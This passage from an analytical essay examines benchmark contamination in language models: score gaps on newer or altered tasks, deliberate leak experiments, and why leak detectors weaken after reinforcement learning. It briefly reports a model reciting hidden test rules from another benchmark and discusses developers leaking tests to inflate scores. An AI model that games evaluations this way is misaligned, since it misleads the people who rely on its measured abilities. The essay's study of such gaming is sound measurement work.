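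The split is more useful for explaining the 24-point gap. Even on new tasks from familiar repositories, the agent did about 20 points worse than on SWE-bench Verified, so unfamiliar code explains at most a small part of the drop. The model may have memorised the old fixes, or the old tasks may be easier.

There is good reason to think the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are easier than those in SWE-bench-Live. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to deal with flaws that made some of the original tasks impossible, whereas SWE-bench-Live relies on automatic checks. Success also depends heavily on the size of the fix. On SWE-bench-Live, the agent solved 48% of tasks whose human fix changed fewer than five lines in one file. It solved fewer than 10% of those whose fix changed three or more files or more than a hundred lines, and none whose fix changed seven or more files. A benchmark with a larger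 share of small fixes would therefore give much higher scores even without leakage. To allow for this, testers would have to compare old and new tasks with fixes of similar size.

Another problem is that the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this test dates from February 2025, so its training data could have included many of the "new" tasks from 2024. The same system collected all the tasks in SWE-bench-Live, so comparing them by date avoids the differences between the two benchmarks. The success rate changed only modestly from quarter to quarter, dipping for tasks from the end of 2024 and recovering for those from early 2025, which were least likely to have been in the training data. This gives no sign that the model had memorised the earlier fixes in the set, but it does not show whether the model had memorised those in SWE-bench Verified.

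Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows how much scores can drop when a benchmark's makers deliberately raise the difficulty. It presents the October 2026 version of the company's coding test, which has stricter grading and larger tasks than version 1.1. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
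| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |

SWE-2's score fell 17 points more than Opus 5.5's between version 1.1 and the newer set. This could mean that SWE-2 had seen version 1.1 or otherwise overfitted to it, but SWE-2 may simply be worse at large tasks. The models' scores on version 1.1 were within 8 points of one another, but even a comparison with a reference model of similar measured ability cannot separate these explanations when the newer tasks demand a different mix of skills.

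### What an alteration can detect

Altering a published problem keeps its subject and format the same, which avoids many of these differences. The bakery problem illustrates three kinds of change:

| Version | Problem | Correct answer | Likely answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A bakery packs rolls 12 to a tray. On Monday it fills 7 trays and sells 59 rolls. How many rolls remain? | 84 − 59 = 25 | 25 |
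| New names and numbers | A pottery packs mugs 15 to a crate. On Friday it fills 8 crates and sells 73 mugs. How many mugs remain? | 120 − 73 = 47 | 25 from the stored answer, 47 from the stored method |
| Irrelevant clause | The original, plus "Six of the rolls are smaller than the others." | 25 | 25 from the stored answer, 19 from a habit of using every number |
| New method | The original, but the bakery starts selling from a new tray only when the last one is empty. How many trays are still full? | 59 rolls use up 4 trays and part of a fifth, so 2 | 25 |

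Changing the names and numbers in a problem catches a model that has memorised the answer, but a model that has memorised the method will still solve it. Balunovic and colleagues raise this objection to altered problems in general, because such problems rely on the same patterns of reasoning as the originals. To catch a memorised method, the tester has to change the problem so that the method no longer works, as in the version about full trays.

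But that version is also harder, because the solver has to notice that the question is now about trays and then deal with a partly empty one. Even someone who had never seen the original might well get the altered version wrong more often, so a lower score would not show that the model had memorised the original. Testers can compare the difficulty of the two versions by giving both to people or to a reference model.

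A model that had memorised the answer "25" would still be right after an irrelevant clause was added, so leakage should make it less sensitive to the clause. A drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence of careless reading than of memorisation, or of a model treating every number in a school problem as relevant, as pupils often do.

### GSM-Symbolic and MATH-Perturb

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most of the models they tested did somewhat worse on the new versions, and the same model's score varied from one set of versions to another. They argued that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. They also found that adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than changing the numbers did, as Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco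 (2025) note in their review of such tests in *None of the Others*.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov published the main criticisms of GSM-Symbolic in a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They pointed out that the templates often produced larger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder. The makers of GSM1k took care to avoid this. Numbers of the same size may also differ in difficulty for a model. Sánchez Salido and colleagues cite work by Razeghi and colleagues in which some GPT-type models did disproportionately well on arithmetic with numbers that were common in their training data. A model might therefore do worse on a new version of a problem without having seen the original.

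The other criticism is that the drop in scores could be due to chance. GSM-Symbolic compares scores on sets of 100 problems. If a model can solve 80% of such problems, its score on a set will have a standard deviation of up to 4 points, so chance alone can explain results of 75% and 85%. Generating dozens of new sets gives a precise average for the altered problems, but there is still only one set of originals to compare it with. Ivanova and colleagues argued that, for most individual models, the drop was within the range that chance could produce. Qiu's later finding that results within a GSM-Symbolic template are highly correlated also supports this criticism.

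These objections show that a fall of a few points was weak evidence that the models weren't reasoning, but they don't show that the models were. The *VeRA* results also suggest that changing the numbers in school arithmetic problems now makes almost no difference to newer models' scores.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) slightly edits difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, so that the original solution method no longer works. It also includes simple edits that leave the method intact. If a model solves the simple edits but fails the hard ones, memorised answers can't be the main reason, because they would have failed on the simple edits too. The model may be applying a familiar method without checking that it fits, or the new method may be harder. Early reasoning models such as o1-mini also lost accuracy on the hard edits, and Huang and colleagues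 saw some models apply the old method where it no longer worked.

Some researchers call the difference between scores on original and altered problems the "reasoning gap". The name implies that the difference is due to reasoning, but the scores alone can't establish that.

### Removing the correct answer from a multiple-choice question

Changing numbers works for arithmetic but not for questions about law or biology. Sánchez Salido and colleagues propose a change that works for almost any multiple-choice question. They replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct choice. A model can no longer succeed by picking the option it associates with the question.

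They tried this on 13,346 questions from MMLU, which is public, and 950 from UNED-Access 2024, a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private set. These are percentages of the original score, so a drop from 80% to 40% counts as a 50% fall. The next table gives some of the English-language results in percentage points instead.

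| Model | MMLU, original → altered | Drop | UNED-Access, original → altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 → 60 | 12 | 60 → 54 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 89 → 65 | 24 | 92 → 77 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 84 → 58 | 26 | 85 → 69 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 → 40 | 46 | 87 → 53 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 → 9 | 57 | 72 → 14 | 58 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 → 29 | 11 | 52 → 26 | 26 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on altered MMLU questions, well below the 25% it would get by guessing among four options. A failure to reason would only bring the score down to 25%, so something must have made the model avoid the correct option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that "none of the others" is seldom right. If so, part of the drop is due to a bias about exam formats.

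The method doesn't completely rule out memory either. On the MMLU question about treating a lack of evidence as proof, a model that remembers "appeal to ignorance" can see that it is missing from the options and conclude that the answer is "none of the others". That takes a small inference, but the knowledge still comes from memory.

The private set gives the study a control that most tests of altered questions lack. If the new format were the only problem, and the two sets were otherwise comparable, scores should drop by about the same amount on both. For o3-mini, the drop is 9 points larger on MMLU, and chance would account for only about 3 of those points. This is consistent with some memorisation of the public questions. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, some at professional level, while the private set covers 11 at university entrance level, and rejecting three wrong options may be easier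 in an easier exam. GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, lost about the same on both sets, and Llama 2 lost more on the private one.

Evidence from translated questions is also mixed. Sánchez Salido and colleagues expected smaller drops on these questions, because a model is less likely to have seen the exact wording, and they found this overall. But on MMLU, both reasoning models in the study lost more in Spanish than in English. DeepSeek-R1-70B lost 28 points in Spanish and 12 in English, while o3-mini lost 26 in Spanish and 24 in English. The most likely reason is that eliminating options is harder for them in Spanish.

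The two reasoning models had the smallest proportional drops on the English MMLU questions. Writing out a chain of thought should help with this task, because the model can examine each option before choosing. But Llama 2 had the third-smallest drop, and it answered only 40% of the original questions correctly. A small drop can mean that a model reasons well or that its original accuracy was low.

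### Disguising a codebase

For software tasks, a tester can change how a project looks without changing what it does. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this with SWE-bench Verified, whose projects are so widely used that most models know them well. They made four changes:

- They reworded the description of the bug.
- They renamed the project's files, functions and other components, so that "QuerySet", for example, could become "LedgerSuite".
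- They reordered the definitions inside files that the fix would affect.
- They rewrote the code around the bug in a different but equivalent form.

They ran the project's tests on the reordered and rewritten versions to make sure that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. All four models did worse on the disguised projects:

| Model | Original | All four changes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
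| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

Gemini's result is not quite comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues tested the model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

The researchers also tested each change separately on the other three models. Renaming had the largest effect, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the bug description lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score by 2 points and didn't lower the scores of the two GPT models. If the models had mainly memorised the benchmark's task descriptions, the rewording should have lowered their scores more. They seem to depend more on familiarity with the projects. In one task from the web framework Django, the agent took 37 actions in the original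 project and 217 in the disguised one, but arrived at the same fix.

The disguise might simply make the tasks harder. A human programmer would probably also be slower in a project with unfamiliar names, especially misleading ones, such as "Ledger" for code that was originally called "Query" because of what it does. Chen and colleagues checked this by disguising 110 tasks from a March 2026 collection, all newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

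The unchanged score is weak evidence that the disguise was harmless, because the model solved so few of these tasks even without it. If the disguise were equally harmful on old and new tasks, the bell-curve model of difficulty would predict a fall from 17% to about 11%, or seven fewer solved tasks. A test with 110 tasks could easily miss an effect of that size.

The number of actions is more convincing. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on the old tasks but only 8% more on the new ones. If the strange names were equally confusing everywhere, the increases should have been more alike. Familiarity with the old projects therefore probably explains a good part of the drop. Chen and colleagues call this memorisation, but a model could get the same benefit from training on Django's manual, without any benchmark task or its solution. The models also kept most of their accuracy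 under the disguise, from about three quarters for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini to more than nine tenths for DeepSeek.

### Changing the task itself: MaxxBench

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced in October 2026, changes what the agent has to do in DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks from the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, the DeepSWE tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the public projects, so models should not have been trained on them through ordinary open-source code. Lo and Lo altered the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks and updated the solutions and tests to match. One change, for example, requires lowercase filenames.

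Lo and Lo found that many agents did much worse on the altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two recent Chinese models, using the same agent software for both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

If the two versions were independent sets of 89 tasks, the 95% intervals for the drops would be roughly 0 to 27 points for DeepSeek and 3 to 28 for Kimi. Because they are versions of the same tasks, the true intervals are probably narrower, and chance is unlikely to explain both drops.

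The replication suggests that the models have overfitted to the benchmark. Training on DeepSWE, or on many tasks made to resemble it, could have this effect, since a model might follow the familiar version of a task and overlook what had changed. The same paper found Kimi K3.1 Pro stating hidden test rules from another benchmark, which makes overfitting more plausible for that model.

But an added requirement also gives an agent another way to fail. Suppose each altered task only added one condition to the original, and each model missed that condition 18% of the time. Even if neither model had ever seen DeepSWE, DeepSeek would then fall from 75.8% to about 62% and Kimi from 83.8% to about 69%, very close to the measured scores. 18% seems high for a requirement as simple as lowercase filenames, but other changes may be harder.

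The replication has no control that could separate these explanations. Testers could create one by writing new tasks in the style of DeepSWE, keeping them private and altering them in the same ways. If models lost about 14 points on these too, the alterations would be making the tasks harder. If they lost only 3 or 4, most of the drop on DeepSWE would come from familiarity with the published tasks or with close imitations of them. This control would require a private set, which altered problems were meant to make unnecessary. A small set might be enough, though, because each task would be compared with its own altered version.

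## Experiments that leak the test on purpose

Researchers who control the training can measure how seeing the test problems affects a model's score. They train two otherwise identical models and include the test problems in only one model's training, as Singh did in *LeakScale* with invented tasks. Scores on newer or altered problems cannot isolate this effect. With real benchmarks, researchers can also train a model on half the problems and measure how much that helps with the other half, a gain that a comparison with a private set would miss.

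### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The largest model had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with at least 7 billion for the other models in this section.

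Adding up to 10 copies of the test to the training data made almost no difference to accuracy, but at around 100 copies accuracy jumped close to its maximum. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04%, however many copies a model had seen, which shows that the models were reciting. Comparing accuracy on the original and altered problems would easily have caught the worst cases, where the gap was close to 100 points.

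But the clean models also solved practically none of the problems, so they had no mathematical skill for the leak to build on. A larger model might learn something general from the same solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that leakage and real skill would interact at larger scales in ways they could not observe. They also trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, so the variation between runs is unknown.

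Even one copy left a trace in the models' probabilities. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts a text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation *C* on training:

loss = *E* + *K* × *C*^(−*α*)

*E* is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it at 3.594 on the MATH test set for clean models, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 36 for the correct next token. For models trained with 316 copies of the test set, it was 0.035, or a probability of about 97%. Nearly all the models trained with a single copy had a loss below 3.594. If the curve holds far beyond the five small model sizes used to fit it, one copy improved prediction of the test more than any amount of clean training could. But it did not improve accuracy, so evidence of a leak does not show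 that the leak raised the score.

### Further training, sampling and long solutions

Schaeffer and colleagues also kept the number of copies fixed and trained some models for up to 16 times as long on fresh text. The extra text lowered the clean models' loss on MATH but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, because the copies now made up a smaller share of the training data. It began to raise the loss at 32 copies for the model with 34 million parameters and at a single copy for the one with 93 million. Kocyigit and Yildirim saw the effect of contamination fade in a similar way.

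Fine-tuning on MATH's official practice problems lowered the test loss only for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test, and raised it for those trained on more than 10. Yet in 14 of 17 conditions it improved the models' predictions on problems with changed numbers, so they were learning some mathematics while losing the memorised solutions. A benchmark score that drops after sensible fine-tuning can therefore be a sign of an earlier leak.

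Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, because a higher temperature makes a model pick less probable tokens more often. Scores hardly changed up to a temperature of about 0.56. At a temperature of 1, the already very low scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test fell by about half, while the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of clean models.

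Recitation is fragile because one wrong token can cause errors in the rest. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right will recite a 100-token solution correctly 37% of the time, and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the largest model, with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

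A model also becomes surer as a recitation goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at the *t*-th token of a solution is roughly *b* + *k* × *t*^(−*c*). Adding up the losses gives the probability of reciting all *T* tokens:

*P*(*T*) ≈ exp[ −*b*(*T* − 1) − *k*(*T*^(1−*c*) − 1)/(1 − *c*) ]

If *b* is above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length. If *b* is practically zero and *c* is 1 or less, it falls more slowly but still approaches zero. With enough copies, *c* rises above 1 and the probability levels off at exp[−*k*/(*c* − 1)], so the model can recite solutions of any length. Raising the temperature lowers the effective value of *c*, which can make the probability approach zero again.

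Reasoning models usually write very long answers at a temperature above 0, so they are unlikely to recite a whole chain of thought from memory. Long answers and high temperatures offer much less protection when a model remembers only the final answer or one decisive step, because it then has to reproduce just a few tokens.

### Leaks during the training of reasoning models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, leaked test problems while turning two ordinary chat models into reasoning models. They leaked a random half of each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025.

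In the fine-tuning stage, the model trained on the leaked questions together with chains of thought from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the set contained 10,000 clean examples and three copies of each of the 622 leaked questions, and the model went through it five times. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model got the questions and a reward for correct answers, but no worked solutions. The next table gives average accuracy across the six benchmarks, in percent:

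| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| Leaked | None | 47.2 | 40.7 |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5 | 35.4 |
| Leaked | Clean | 45.5 | 41.7 |
| Clean | Leaked | 39.7 | 37.6 |

Leaking the test during fine-tuning added 8.8 points for Qwen and 7.4 for Llama. The gains might have been larger with better solutions, because Wang and colleagues leaked a wrong attempt whenever QwQ failed a question all 64 times. This happened for 43% of the questions in one benchmark, Minerva Math.

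Leaking the questions only in reinforcement learning changed scores little, by −0.8 points for Qwen and +2.2 for Llama. This may explain why Olmo 3 Instruct solved only about a third of ZebraLogic even though half of the puzzles were in its reinforcement-learning data. However, the reinforcement learning in this experiment was short, and a longer run could have a larger effect.

Reinforcement learning on clean data did not eliminate the score inflation caused by fine-tuning on leaked test problems. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1 points of inflation remained for Qwen, but their baseline is a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. Compared with a clean model that had the same reinforcement learning, the remaining inflation is 5.0 points for Qwen and 6.3 for Llama. The reinforcement learning may have removed some of the inflation, but two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems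 each, so the change could be noise.

### Why detectors find so little afterwards

Most leak detectors assume that a model is more confident on problems it has seen. Wang and colleagues tested ten of them by how often they ranked a leaked question above one that had not leaked, where guessing would score 50%. Right after Qwen was fine-tuned on the leaked questions, the best detector scored 89%, and a simple one that uses only the average log-probability of the model's answers scored 75%. After a short run of reinforcement learning on unrelated problems, their scores fell to 80% and 61%. By 156 training steps, the simple detector was close to guessing. Further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak in this way.

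Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO and many related methods. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability far from its previous value. When they removed it from GRPO, the simple detector lost 2 points instead of 14. In another method, RAFT++, the detector scored 58% with clipping and 74% without.

Their explanation is that a model's correct answers to unfamiliar problems include more unusual attempts. Clipping weakens the influence of those attempts, so training favours the ordinary correct ones, and the model's confidence on unseen problems catches up with its confidence on seen ones. The mathematical argument assumes that reinforcement learning uses both halves of the benchmark, but the main experiment used neither. The tests with and without clipping are therefore the better evidence.

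A developer could also leak the test at the very end. Wang and colleagues took four finished reasoning models and fine-tuned them for seven passes on nothing but the leaked half, with chains of thought. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points:

| Model | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 11.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 9.4 points |
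| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 4.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 2.7 points |

Part of this rise might come from practice at solving problems rather than from the leak, since the baseline is the same model before any extra training. A model fine-tuned for just as long on other problems would have been a better baseline.

This time the detectors performed poorly even without further reinforcement learning. The one that had reached 89% now averaged 59%. The models had become more confident on both the leaked and unleaked halves, by a similar margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that long chains of thought teach a model how to handle this kind of problem rather than making it memorise particular answers. Their main results give one score per benchmark, so they do not show how much accuracy rose on the problems that had not leaked.

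### Gains on problems that did not leak

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, on copies of half the problems in a benchmark, with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the copies were exact and others were semantic duplicates. The researchers then tested the model separately on the original problems from each half, and on a related benchmark. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, consists of stories that take several steps of inference to understand.

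The table gives changes from the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, in percentage points. The fifth column is the public–private gap a tester would measure if the seen half were public and the unseen half private.

| Benchmark | Copies | Seen half | Unseen half | Resulting gap | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic | +21.5 | +21.9 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
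| ZebraLogic | Exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | 5.0 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| MBPP | Exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | 14.2 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic | +8.7 | +7.2 | 1.5 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the leak raised the public score by more than 20 points but left almost no gap between the public and private scores. On MBPP, comparison with a private set can catch the effect of exact copies, but not that of semantic duplicates. Rewording the problems does not always help detect a leak. Paraphrases barely changed the ZebraLogic scores, and when Spiesberger and colleagues also shuffled and substituted parts of the puzzles, accuracy fell by more than 8 points on both halves.

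The MuSR result is the cleanest of the three because Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing resembling MuSR in the parts of Olmo's training data they searched. Problems from ZebraLogic and MBPP had already leaked into that data, so the "unseen" halves of those two sets were not entirely new to the model.

It is debatable whether the rise on the unseen half counts as inflation. None of those problems had leaked. The model had learned from 125 worked examples by a much stronger model and had improved at that type of problem, as it might have with legitimate practice material. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning the gains extend to new problems from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

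The evidence for the second half of that definition is weak. The related benchmark for MuSR is TrueDetective, on which Olmo scored 28%, barely above the 24% it would get by guessing. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic is a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues concede both points. HumanEval is much more similar to MBPP, and the score on it rose by almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates. The skills a model learns from leaked problems may therefore transfer more widely than the label implies.

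They also checked whether training on similar material would raise scores. Fine-tuning on the items in Olmo's data that were closest to MuSR changed its accuracy by less than 3 points. But those items had a similarity to MuSR of only about 0.4, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A stronger check would be to train on new stories in the style of MuSR, written without reference to any test problem. If that also raised scores by 20 points, the gain would come from practice on that type of problem, and leakage would add little.

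### How much of the gain a private set misses

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment with a lower dose and a clean comparison model. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples. In the contaminated version, 500 of these were semantic duplicates of MuSR problems, four for each problem in the seen half. After ten passes, the contaminated models led the clean ones by these margins:

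| Model | Seen half | Unseen half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |

A tester who compared public with private scores would see only the gap in the last column, which is between a quarter and a third of what the leak added to the public score. Even that gap could be hard to detect, because for a model that scores 75% on the public problems, reliably finding a 4-point gap takes about 1,900 problems in each set. The recall formula starts from the gap, so it would also greatly underestimate the leak's effect.

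Olmo's result is less secure than the two Qwen models' results. After five passes, the contaminated versions of both Qwen models already had a clear lead on the unseen half, while Olmo's contaminated and clean versions did equally well. Part of Olmo's later gap arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

Subtracting a reference model's gap doesn't recover the missing part, because the gain on private problems has already cancelled out. Recovering it would require a clean version of the same model, which only the developer could train. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one, provided the model scores well above chance on it. A large gain on one and none on the other would then be a warning.

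A private score can still be accurate for its own kind of problem. The contaminated models solved more new MuSR stories than the clean models did. The score misleads readers only if they take it as evidence of a broader skill, or take the small gap as proof that nothing leaked.

How much transfers evidently depends on the model and the material. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were trained on complete solutions hundreds of times and still could not solve the problems when the numbers changed. Olmo was trained on chains of thought for 125 stories and did as well on 125 others. Its greater starting ability may explain the difference, since it is more than 20 times the size of the largest of those models and could already solve most MuSR problems. This is a guess, because no experiment here varies starting ability while holding everything else fixed.

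### How realistic the doses are

A common objection to such experiments is that nobody would leak this much by accident. The doses differ widely:

| Experiment | Stage | Share of the training data | Times the model met each leaked problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues, largest model, 100 copies | Pre-training | 2% | 100 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | First fine-tuning | 16% | 15 |
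| Wang and colleagues, finished reasoning models | Final fine-tuning | 100% | At least 7 |
| Spiesberger and colleagues, lower dose | Fine-tuning | 5% | 40, as different versions |

The pre-training dose is the hardest to translate to commercial models. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 2% of a 30-trillion-token training run, roughly the scale of some Llama 4 models, would be more than 400,000 copies. But matching the share may be a mistake, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Longer training on fresh text reduces that gain. Their threshold of about 100 copies therefore can't be applied to a frontier model.

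Wang and colleagues are mostly concerned with a developer who leaks the test deliberately to climb a leaderboard. Their doses would be extreme for an accidental leak, but such a developer could choose any dose, and fine-tuning on a few hundred problems takes little compute.

Only Spiesberger and colleagues tried to derive a dose from real training data. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data, made up of 1% of its pre-training text and all of its later training sets. They retrieved the training items most similar to each problem in CodeForces and MBPP, then used a language model to judge whether those items were semantic duplicates of the problem. The model identified at least one duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and 100% of the MBPP problems.

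These percentages depend on how many candidates the judge checks. For each problem, it checked 100 matches from each of five datasets, so a small rate of false alarms could give many problems a spurious duplicate. Compared with human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues had a second model re-examine the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. When they counted only the closest match, the CodeForces figure was 28%. The true figure could also be higher than 76%, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the search left out 99% of the pre-training text.

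The MuSR experiment used the rate of duplicates found for MBPP. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training items. But MBPP problems involve writing short, everyday functions, while MuSR stories are long and unusual, and the search had found no duplicates of them. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if MuSR duplicates were as common in training data as duplicates of beginners' programming exercises, but not how much MuSR scores are inflated in practice.

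Spiesberger and colleagues reply that commercial models are probably exposed to more leaked test material than Olmo. Their training collections are larger, and developers now generate rephrased material in bulk, which can unintentionally multiply duplicates. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

### Random rewards and a leak nobody planted

Test problems seem to have leaked into the Qwen2.5 models' ordinary pre-training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used subset of MATH. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. On problems from a May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none and correctly answered 2%.

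Wu and colleagues reproduced a strange reinforcement learning result first found by other researchers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when its answers were rewarded at random, so that the rewards contained no information about mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or got worse under the same training.

Clipping can explain why random rewards have any effect. It typically keeps a token's new probability within 20% of the old one. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so random pushes up and down cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, only the lower limit ever applies, and the pushes leave a net upward drift. Random rewards therefore make a model more likely to write what it was already likely to write. According to Wu and colleagues, on MATH-500 this includes answers it has memorised.

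Some of the gain comes simply from the model getting used to the chat format. The base model solved 72.2% of MATH-500 when given the bare question, but only 50.6% when the question was in the official chat format. Reinforcement learning raised the chat-format score most of the way to the bare-question score. A model can make that gain of about 20 points without learning any mathematics or recalling anything new.

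To test the role of leakage, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with up to 20 operations and trained Qwen on those with 5 and with 10. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and ended up better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When they rewarded wrong answers, performance collapsed. They conclude that leakage explains the gains on MATH-500 and reject the explanation that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from noisy training.

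That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Long decimal arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and it was scored with partial credit for close answers, whereas MATH-500 answers are marked right or wrong. More importantly, if the clipping argument is right, random rewards should produce gains wherever a model is already confident of the right answer, whether it remembers that answer or can work it out. Wu and colleagues put a typical token probability on the 10-step expressions at about 0.5, so random rewards should have done nothing there even if the expressions had leaked.

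The completed problems are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 was trained on much of MATH-500. The arithmetic test is weaker evidence that random rewards worked because of this. A better test would use new competition problems that Qwen solves about as often, and with as much confidence, as those in MATH-500. If random rewards still helped on these, memorisation could not be the main reason they work.

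## Direct traces of memorised test items

Comparing scores can at best suggest that a problem was in a model's training data. Sometimes there is more direct evidence, because the model writes out part of the test, as Qwen2.5 did when it completed MATH-500 problems, or because somebody finds the test in the training data. Such traces can be much better evidence of a leak than a score gap, but they are less useful for estimating how many points the leak added.

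### Weak and strong signals

If the bakery problem had leaked, a tester might notice any of these signs:

| Signal | What the tester sees | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | The model gives the problem's text a higher probability than that of similar problems | The wording is ordinary |
| Marker string | The model writes out a random code from the benchmark's files | A web page about the benchmark quoted the code |
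| Completion | Given the problem up to "fills 7 trays and", the model continues with "sells 59 rolls" | The rest was easy to guess |
| Reproduction | After answering a different question, the model writes out the whole bakery problem, with "25" | Very few, unless the test's problems resemble one another |

The likelihood a model assigns to a single problem is weak evidence of whether that problem leaked into its training data. In tests by Wang and colleagues, three simple likelihood measures ranked a leaked question above an unleaked one about 73% of the time. Their best detector, LiRA, did so 89% of the time, but it assumes access to data like the model's training data, which outsiders seldom have. If the scores for leaked and unleaked questions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the unleaked questions would catch only about 22% of the leaked ones with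 the simple measures, and 54% with LiRA.

Benchmark makers add marker strings, also called canaries, to their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. A typical marker has more than 10³⁶ possible values, so a model that reproduces it must have been trained on text containing it. But that text may have been a discussion of the benchmark that included no test problems. A model trained on a copy of the test without the marker would not learn the marker from that copy.

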